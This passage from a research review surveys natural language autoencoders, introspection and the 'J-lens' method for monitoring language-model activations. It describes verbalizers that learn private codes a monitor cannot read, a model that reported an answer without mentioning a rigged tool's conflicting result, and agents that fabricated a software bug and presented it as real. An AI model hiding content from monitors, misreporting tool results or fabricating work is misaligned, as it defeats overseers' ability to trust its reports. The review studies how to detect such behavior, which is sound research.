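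Training can even favor a false name over no name. The invented name "Sophie Laurent" conveys that the text has just named a French woman, which is true and probably helps the reconstructor. If leaving the name out raises the error to 0.30, the reward falls to 1.20, and the verbalizer learns to keep inventing names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

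In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the summaries in the warm start with entirely implausible statements, then trained the NLA on reconstruction as usual. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the resulting NLA reached a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. A judge model found 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. An NLA can therefore reconstruct nearly as well as a normal one while making almost no plausible claims, though the judge found few of the normal NLA's claims plausible either.

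### Themes, details and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the NLA for Opus 4.6 makes false claims about the text the target has read. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same during training while reconstruction improved.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA is more reliable about the general topic, such as the Joseon dynasty, than about a king's name or the wording of a quotation. Most false claims were at least related to the text. According to one description, the text mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of court annals, but the text concerned such records without naming that one. An error like this might still be faithful to the target,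 because the target could represent a source that it associates with the topic. Comparing the claim with the text doesn't show whether the source's name came from the target or the verbalizer.

When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, they also found that claims in the final description were more often true if they had appeared at earlier tokens. But neighboring activations are similar, so they could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake. In the Taboo experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, "book" and "song" kept appearing whatever the secret word was.

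The reconstructor was only a weak check on single claims. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, its reconstruction error rose more on average for true claims than for false ones, and more for related false claims than for unrelated ones, but these differences were noisy for individual texts.

All of these results concern claims about the input, which a reader can check. They don't give an error rate for claims about what the model plans or suspects.

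### More useful and less accurate

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open-weight models and got a less favorable result. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, rather than staying flat. The two studies used different target models and judges, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

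The descriptions became more useful over the same period. In the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, the text contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims. Yet a model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. For example, one source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description wrongly gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, but a reader still learns that the text has just given someone's real name.

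A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. The judge saw only the text before the activation, so it could give that label to a correct claim about what the model was going to write.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the verbalizer describes it as "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" shows that the activation points right, and the verbalizer gets rewarded for it.

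The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and produced fewer writing defects. But most of its claims still lacked support, and its reward doesn't require them to be true either.

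### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. An editing model changes one claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative and leaves the rest alone, which gives $z_{\neg c}$. The reconstructor then processes both versions. The score $\tilde r$ is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the true activation, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the quantity of interest is how far it drops:

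$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the description's score by more than a threshold, such as 0.05. Suppose the description of the museum text scores 0.84. If changing "Sophie Laurent" to "Anne Dubois" lowers the score to 0.83, the name is not grounded, but if changing the museum to a bank lowers it to 0.50, the museum is. The reconstructor uses a grounded claim, but the claim may still be false.

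Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, all of which a language model had labeled salient. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded. That share was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10.

Dingeto presents these figures as a lower bound, because the test misses many claims. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. The edits also need checking, because one editing model often rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

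Many of the details may not be in the activation. Simple classifiers given a single activation were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. When the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific descriptions has to guess them.

When a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Its reward rose because it merged and rearranged sentences, but a separate audit found no improvement.

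### Tests for private codes

A description could also contain information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this when they paraphrased, shuffled and translated the descriptions. These changes made reconstruction slightly worse, but the effect didn't grow during training, as it probably would have if the two models had been developing a code in the wording.

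Removing contradictions from a description, or compressing it to two or three sentences, did more damage than the edits above and made reconstruction substantially worse. The researchers expected this because both edits remove information, but the result also suggests that some of the contradictory statements were helping the reconstructor.

Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen NLA. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89 percent of the original score, descriptions with their words shuffled kept 37 percent, and descriptions with their content words masked kept 4 percent. The score therefore seems to depend on the text's general meaning.

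But these tests can't rule out a code made of false statements. A French translation of the museum description still contains "Sophie Laurent", so if the verbalizer used that name to encode something else, the translation would preserve it.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in a synthetic setting, where small models read stories built from a template. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where the researcher takes the activation, then an activity and something the person finds. In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description scored 0.94:

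| Word in the description | True word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The one correct word has little effect on the reconstruction, while three wrong words have a large effect. "Paint" can't be a report of the activity, because the target had not reached that part of the story. The verbalizer and reconstructor seem to have learned to use the wrong words as signals for something else in the activation.

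Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto scored the descriptions with a second reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's output. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

These models are tiny and the template allows only a few words in each place, which may make codes easier to learn. Dingeto attributes the high score of the released Qwen NLA to the general topic rather than to codes. Dingeto also shows that someone can edit a description to make it false with little loss of score, so a good reconstruction score shouldn't count as evidence that a description is true where anyone has a reason to deceive.

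### Training the target model to keep content readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's own training, small linear classifiers read its activations and predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred. Their loss is added to the usual language-modeling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

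The target therefore learns to keep these facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. In the synthetic stories, explanations from new NLAs trained on such a target almost always gave the chosen facts correctly, and the codes disappeared.

The effect was weaker in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. With RECAP, 44 percent of the words in the verbalizer's output were in the text, compared with 6 percent without it. A newly trained classifier was more reliable than the verbalizer. It ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. With 64 chosen words, any loss in language-modeling performance was too small to distinguish from zero.

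RECAP requires the developer to decide in advance which content matters, and it gave no advantage for other words. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. RECAP also shows what the target stores, not what the target uses. It may suit a developer who wants to monitor a fixed list of things, but it wouldn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

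### Tests modeled on audits

Dingeto's results concern details of the input, which auditors can usually look up themselves. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests closer to what an auditor wants to know, using Qwen3-8B as the target model.

- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA describes activations from a text whose author has some attribute that the text doesn't state: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen then has to name the attribute, either from the text or from the descriptions.
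- **Hint influence.** Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it gets the last question wrong, a judge has to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark misled it. The truth comes from asking again without the mark.
- **Fabrication.** Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases where it invents an answer without admitting it. A judge checks whether the descriptions refer to the answer as invented, as with "mock license records".

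On the latent-knowledge test, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. This is good evidence that an NLA can bring out something the target can't or won't report when asked. But this information isn't strictly privileged, because Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The extra accuracy might also come partly from the verbalizer's training, which began with summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

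The hint test is stricter than an earlier one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues because it checks whether the mark changed Qwen's answer, which depends on how Qwen would have answered without the mark. The earlier test checked only a fact about the text, namely whether the mark indicated right or wrong options.

The fabrication test had a false-positive rate of only about 1 percent on honest transcripts. But its results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare versions of the NLA.

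They also used simpler tests, such as finding the secret word in the Taboo game, detecting a concept they had added to the activations, and naming a method the target could have used on a math problem. The math test is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the judge checks whether the method fits the problem and the answer, not whether the target used it.

### More layers, more positions and fewer false claims

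A standard NLA reads one layer, but some information is easier to find in others. For six of the secret words, the standard NLA did better with activations from an early layer than with those from layer 24, on which it had trained. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a multilayer NLA, which receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one token but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was better than the standard NLA at finding these words and the added concepts, and about as good or better on the other tests.

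The next change adds information from earlier tokens. The verbalizer receives one more vector, a weighted average of transformed earlier activations:

$$z(t)=\sum_{s<t}a_s\,W_V\,h(s),\qquad a_s\propto\exp\big(\tau\cos(h(t),W_K\,h(s))\big)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the layer-24 activation at token $s$, and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the number $\tau$ are learned during training. Tokens whose transformed activations resemble the current token's get more weight. This improved the identification of a book's period but made little difference elsewhere.

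To reduce false claims, the researchers added a judge to the last 50 of 550 training iterations. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gives each description an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9, based on the preceding text and four continuations sampled from the target. Training adds $\beta(s-5)/4$ to the reward, with $\beta$ chosen so that accuracy accounts for about half the variation in reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLA became less sensitive to added concepts but did not get clearly worse at anything else.

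An earlier version applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, which made the descriptions vague. For an announcement about a Korean language program that mentions Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout avoided this error by being less specific, describing an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". A short phase of supervision at the end of training made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

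The combined recipe beat the standard one on most tests, but not on hint influence or the age of bloggers.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to describe long transcripts with less compute by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. How well this works depends on how widely the information is spread across the tokens. The secret word in Taboo is easiest to find at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows dilute it. Signs of fabrication appear throughout the invented passage, so a wider window helps until it extends beyond the passage. Training on averages of up to 256 activations reduced the loss for secret words and added concepts.

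### Abilities that decline while reconstruction improves

Scores on all the tests rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and added concepts for most of the training. They stopped improving on hint influence and bloggers' ages, and got worse on math methods and the period of books even though reconstruction was still improving.

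Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information isn't in the activations, which would explain why neither more training nor a better recipe helped with hints. This wouldn't explain the declines, because the information was in the descriptions earlier. The verbalizer may be replacing it with something that contributes more to reconstruction.

A verbalizer can improve reconstruction simply by repeating the input. When a verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its longest verbatim quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. Such quotations are no use to an auditor who has the text, so training an NLA until reconstruction stops improving may make it less useful for auditing.

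### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Bazzani and Mossing's result on hints agrees with a larger study. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help an agent predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's behavior.

The examples of odd behavior came from real conversations, and their causes weren't planted. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 investigated them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

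Each experiment yielded a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features.

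None of the tools helped the predictor. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, its AUROC with tools differed from its AUROC with only the transcript by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the setting, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Showing the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts didn't help either.

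The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, a judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. The predictor had to infer a cause from two ideas appearing near each other. The descriptions sometimes gave it a useful clue, such as an association the model had memorized, but just as often they were misleading or left out what mattered.

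This is consistent with the successes with secret words and hidden objectives. Fine-tuning a model to hide something leaves content in its activations that doesn't appear in the prompt, and this stands out in a description. But the cause of an everyday mistake is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so their test is only a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way. Activations may still contain the missing connection in a form that current tools don't reveal.

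They also questioned how much NLAs help auditors come up with hypotheses. They described four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated to two older Claude models, and asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. For the answers in Russian, Opus 4.1 ranked the published cause, faulty training data, first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have helped the models a little. Still, the results weaken the case that auditors needed an NLA to think of the explanation.

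### What to check before relying on a claim

A reader can rely on some claims in an NLA's descriptions after a suitable check, and the check depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Check | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The theme of the text | Read the text | Usually right, but rarely news to someone who has the text |
| A name, number or quotation from the text | Search the text for it | Assume that it is invented if it isn't there |
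| Something the model is hiding | See whether it recurs across tokens and samples, and whether it also appears for models with other secrets | A good lead if it passes both |
| A suspicion or plan | Change the conditions that should affect it, or edit the activation | Better for comparing conditions than for judging one transcript |
| The cause of a behavior | Edit the prompt and run the model again | Rely on the new run, not on the description |
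| A fault in the training data | Search the training data | Reliable once someone finds the examples |

One description can contain claims that need different checks. In a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and they also referred to deception.

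The researchers checked the claim about the early answer by tracing which features influenced the output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The claim about deception had no such support. It appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user. That seems the more likely reading, but it rests only on when the descriptions appeared.

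## Training models to report on their own internal states

Developers usually start a verbalizer from a copy of the target model because they expect a model to interpret its own activations better than another model would. If so, they might also be able to train models to report accurately on their own internal states when a user asks. Researchers have tested this with questions whose answers they can check, but other models, and even simple classifiers, have often done just as well.

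### The privileged access hypothesis

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested verbalizers on invented people.) Barez and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different claim, that a model interpreting itself can access internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior.

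Testing the claim about behavior requires a control given only the model's inputs and outputs. To compare models, researchers train a copy of the target model and a different model on the same questions about the target, then test both on new questions. If they do equally well, the training data alone could explain the result. If the copy does better, it may have used something that only the target has, but the other model may also be worse at the task in general, or its representations may be too different for it to interpret the target's activations.

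### Interpretability results as training answers

People can't tell what a vector represents by looking at it, so Li and colleagues took the correct answers from existing interpretability tools. The model they trained, called the explainer, learns to write these answers much as a LatentQA verbalizer does, though the verbalizer's answers come from the source text.

Li and colleagues used three kinds of question:

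- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a direction from the target in place of a word and describes the texts that activate it. The answers are existing labels for sparse autoencoder features.
- **Activation patching.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what. The researchers get the correct answer by making the replacement.
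- **Input ablation.** The target reads a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint, and the researchers check by removing it.

Answers from the second and third procedures record what the target did. The feature labels are less reliable, because another model wrote them from example texts. In a simulation test, the explainer's own descriptions of new features scored 45.1, slightly higher than the existing labels, which scored 43.3.

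Li and colleagues trained only the explainer and kept the target frozen. Even when both start as the same model, the explainer describes that model as it was before the training, so this isn't quite self-explanation.

The table shows their results for features of Llama-3.1-8B, with all scores out of 100. One column gives scores from a judge model that compared each description with the existing label, for 1,550 features left out of training. The other two columns give simulation scores for kinds of vector that the explainers were not trained on.

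| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
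| SelfIE, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

After training, the target scores nearly twice as high on new features as untrained SelfIE. The explainer also does much better than a method that copies the label of the most similar training feature, so it has learned to do more than look up training labels.

Qwen3-8B comes fairly close on new features but falls far behind on full activations, where even SelfIE scores twice as high. SelfIE's scores are generous, though, because they count the best of five attempts. Qwen had to learn a linear map from the target's activation space to its own, and it learned only from features, so the map probably works badly for other vectors. The gap between 50 and 21 may therefore be due more to the map than to self-knowledge.

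### Self-access or similar representations

Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, does about as well as the target on every measure, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come from being the target. The instruction-tuned version does slightly better on new features and a few points worse on the other measures.

The 70-billion-parameter model provides a more direct test. When its linear map started from random values, it did worse than Qwen, despite being much larger than any other explainer. Li and colleagues then fitted the map in advance to convert the target's activations on a text into the large model's activations on the same text. This raised the large model's score from 64 to 74 on new features and from 13 to 34 on full activations, although it only improved the map and gave the model no additional access to the target.

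These results suggest that a model explains itself well mainly because no other model has more similar representations. Li and colleagues also think that similarity predicts how well an explainer does, but they count the results as support for privileged access. Whether the results support it depends on how the term is defined. Every explainer in this experiment receives the same vector, so the target has no information that the others lack and is only better at interpreting the vector.

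With 0.8 percent of the training features, the target reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent. Because labels take a lot of compute to produce, this is a good reason to start an explainer from a copy of the target.

The other two kinds of question were about Qwen3-8B's behavior, and a prediction counted as correct only if it correctly said both whether Qwen's answer changed and what the new answer was. Qwen predicted the effect of activation patching correctly 64 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 54 percent of the time. For the effect of removing hints, Qwen was right 83 percent of the time and Llama 58 percent. Without training, Qwen was right less than 10 percent of the time on either task. It predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, though the answer changed in about half.

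The large gap on hints can't come from translating activations, because both explainers receive only text. A copy of Qwen can probably predict Qwen's answer by starting to answer the question itself, while Llama has to predict another model's mistakes on exam questions. Li and colleagues compared only these two models here, so a close relative of Qwen might have done as well as the copy.

### Predicting one's own behavior

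The comparison between a model trained on itself and a model trained on another goes back to *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues had models predict their own behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes the main result as a success, since a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than an equally informed outside model did. It also repeats a caveat from Binder and colleagues that the model may have been simulating its own processing. This would count as privileged access, but it wouldn't require the model to represent anything about its own states.

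Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how prompt edits change behavior, using claims about themselves and about each other. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but in both cases the model trained on the other did as well as the model trained on itself. They also point out that earlier results on hints conflict, since Binder and colleagues found no privileged access and Li and colleagues did. Simulation might explain part of the pattern. A copy of a model can compute a one-letter answer as it reads the question, but it can't easily compute how often a behavior would appear across many long responses.

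*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song and colleagues, tested knowledge that people seem to access by introspection, such as whether a sentence is acceptable, which speakers can judge without being able to state the rule. Song and colleagues found no privileged self-knowledge of this kind in language models. They also object that in earlier tests, a model may have predicted itself better than another model did because the two had different training data, rather than because it introspected. Barez and colleagues mention a similar negative result from 2026, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

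The most favorable result comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), as described by Singh and colleagues. Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options, then asked the models to report the weights. For example, training might teach a model to give an apartment's price five times as much weight as its size. The reports were accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the study had strong controls against inferring them from the input. But the models may have stored knowledge about their own preferences during training, in which case the reports don't show that the models observed their decisions as they made them.

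Singh and colleagues then reexamined two studies in which models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each labeled according to where the model's activation lies along some direction, and then has to label new sentences. Models can do this, but so can a classifier that receives only the vectors for the input words, before any of the model's processing. When Singh and colleagues chose a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

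The other study asked models to predict how strongly their own knowledge competes with a false statement in the prompt. On one version of the task, Llama-3-70B had an accuracy of 0.46, while a classifier given only the vectors for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50. Therefore, neither study shows that the model used its internal states.

### Asking a model whether someone changed its activations

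In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. The models detected these injections with some accuracy. The prompt doesn't reveal whether an injection has happened, so this design does require privileged access, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

In Lindsey's experiment, the activations were either normal or altered, so a model could pass by reporting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept but nobody directly alters its activations. All four open-weight models they tested often reported an injection in this condition, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is odd, but not whether the cause is in the prompt or in their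 activations. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the Claude models Lindsey used, so the finding may not hold for those models.

Lederman and Mahowald also found in 2026 that models can detect that a concept has been injected but fail to identify it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Fornasiere and colleagues showing that language models recognize random noise in their activations, even though the noise doesn't represent any concept.

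A model that could distinguish injections from odd prompts still might not be monitoring itself in a strong sense. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. The rule would often be right, but it wouldn't count as introspection. They therefore require, besides privileged access, that the model have a representation about its other representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Behavior alone can't establish that a model has one. Whether this second condition matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to detect tampering doesn't need the model to introspect, but does need it not to report tampering when a prompt is merely strange.

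### Finding the representations a model can verbalize

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that some of a model's representations are much easier for it to put into words than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either at once or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects the final layer, averaged over token positions and a thousand texts:

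$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. This gives a ranked list of words for each activation. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts separates words the model is generally disposed to output from words that only happen to come next in one text.

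The method gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in activations.

They tested its role by exchanging two concepts. For the directions $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ of a source word and a target word, they measure the activation's coordinates $c$ along both, swap the two numbers with $\sigma$, and leave the rest alone:

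$$h\leftarrow h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinks of a sport, and its activation has a coordinate of 5 for soccer and 1 for rugby. The swap changes these to 1 for soccer and 5 for rugby. In the actual experiment, the model had chosen soccer but reported rugby after the swap. Swapping a word that the model never says can also change its answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

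The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it isn't surprising that they affect reports. To test whether other representations of the same concept would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | Reported item: the new item reaches the top five answers | Two-step question: the top answer changes to match |
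|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the reported items, the part of the concept vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance but had nearly all the effect on the report. The last row suggests the rest of the vector affects the answer mostly when later layers copy its content into the J-space.

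They also repeated a version of Lindsey's experiment. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, the model reported lightning when asked about an injected thought, but didn't mention it earlier in its response. Turning off the 1 percent of attention heads that best pass J-space content between tokens reduced the rate of such reports from 54 to 9 percent, while turning off randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it. This is better evidence of a specific pathway than a correct report alone, though it doesn't meet the second condition that Singh and colleagues set.

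### Content a model uses but can't report

A model can use information without having it in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so another representation of the language must have guided its writing.

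In another test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines.

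So a model may give an inaccurate account of its reasoning because the relevant process never reached the J-space, in which case asking it to be more honest wouldn't help. The earlier addition example may be such a case, since a model can describe carrying the one even if its circuits add in some other way. However, the line-length test shows that a question can put information into a form the model can report. The report may then be correct about the information without describing how the model used it.

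Li and colleagues' explainers can describe features that a model might never mention unprompted, but they receive each feature's vector as part of the input. A model that describes these vectors well may still be unable to report the same features when they are active during ordinary processing.

The J-lens also misses content. Like the logit lens, it can only rank single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its ranked list can show that "spider" and "legs" are present but not how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the J-space is enough for monitoring, partly because a model could learn a harmful behavior so well that it becomes automatic and bypasses the J-space.

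### Replies and a partial replication

Anthropic published replies from outside experts together with the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory of human consciousness compare the J-space with that theory. The theory holds that a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once, including speech. The neuroscientists consider the parallel strong but list several differences, such as a transformer's lack of sustained recurrent activity. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

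In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are especially accessible, but doubt that they form a unified system. The J-lens might group representations that have little in common except a strong effect on later words. If so, a model might be able to report some kinds of content but not others, for reasons that the lens doesn't reveal.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the J-lens. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and the results on processing across languages replicated. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. For two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these results don't show that the model reasons through the intermediate step.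 Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the failures. He is still convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it.

### When training a report changes the model

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for reports, training its reports could also change its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They cut off task transcripts partway through, asked the model to reflect, and trained it only on the reflection, which applied a set of ethical principles. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect.

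One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created a fake one. The model wrote a progress summary for each transcript, and a grader scored each summary from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the average rose to 0.22, but doing the same to the untrained model had no effect. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on concepts that the training placed in the J-space.

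Training a deployed model to explain itself is a promising way to make it more honest, but its explanations may become more accurate partly because its behavior has changed to match them. This complicates the use of self-reports as evidence, because someone who wants to know why the original model behaved as it did would still need to study the original model. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the target model frozen.

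## How descriptions in words differ from exposed mechanisms

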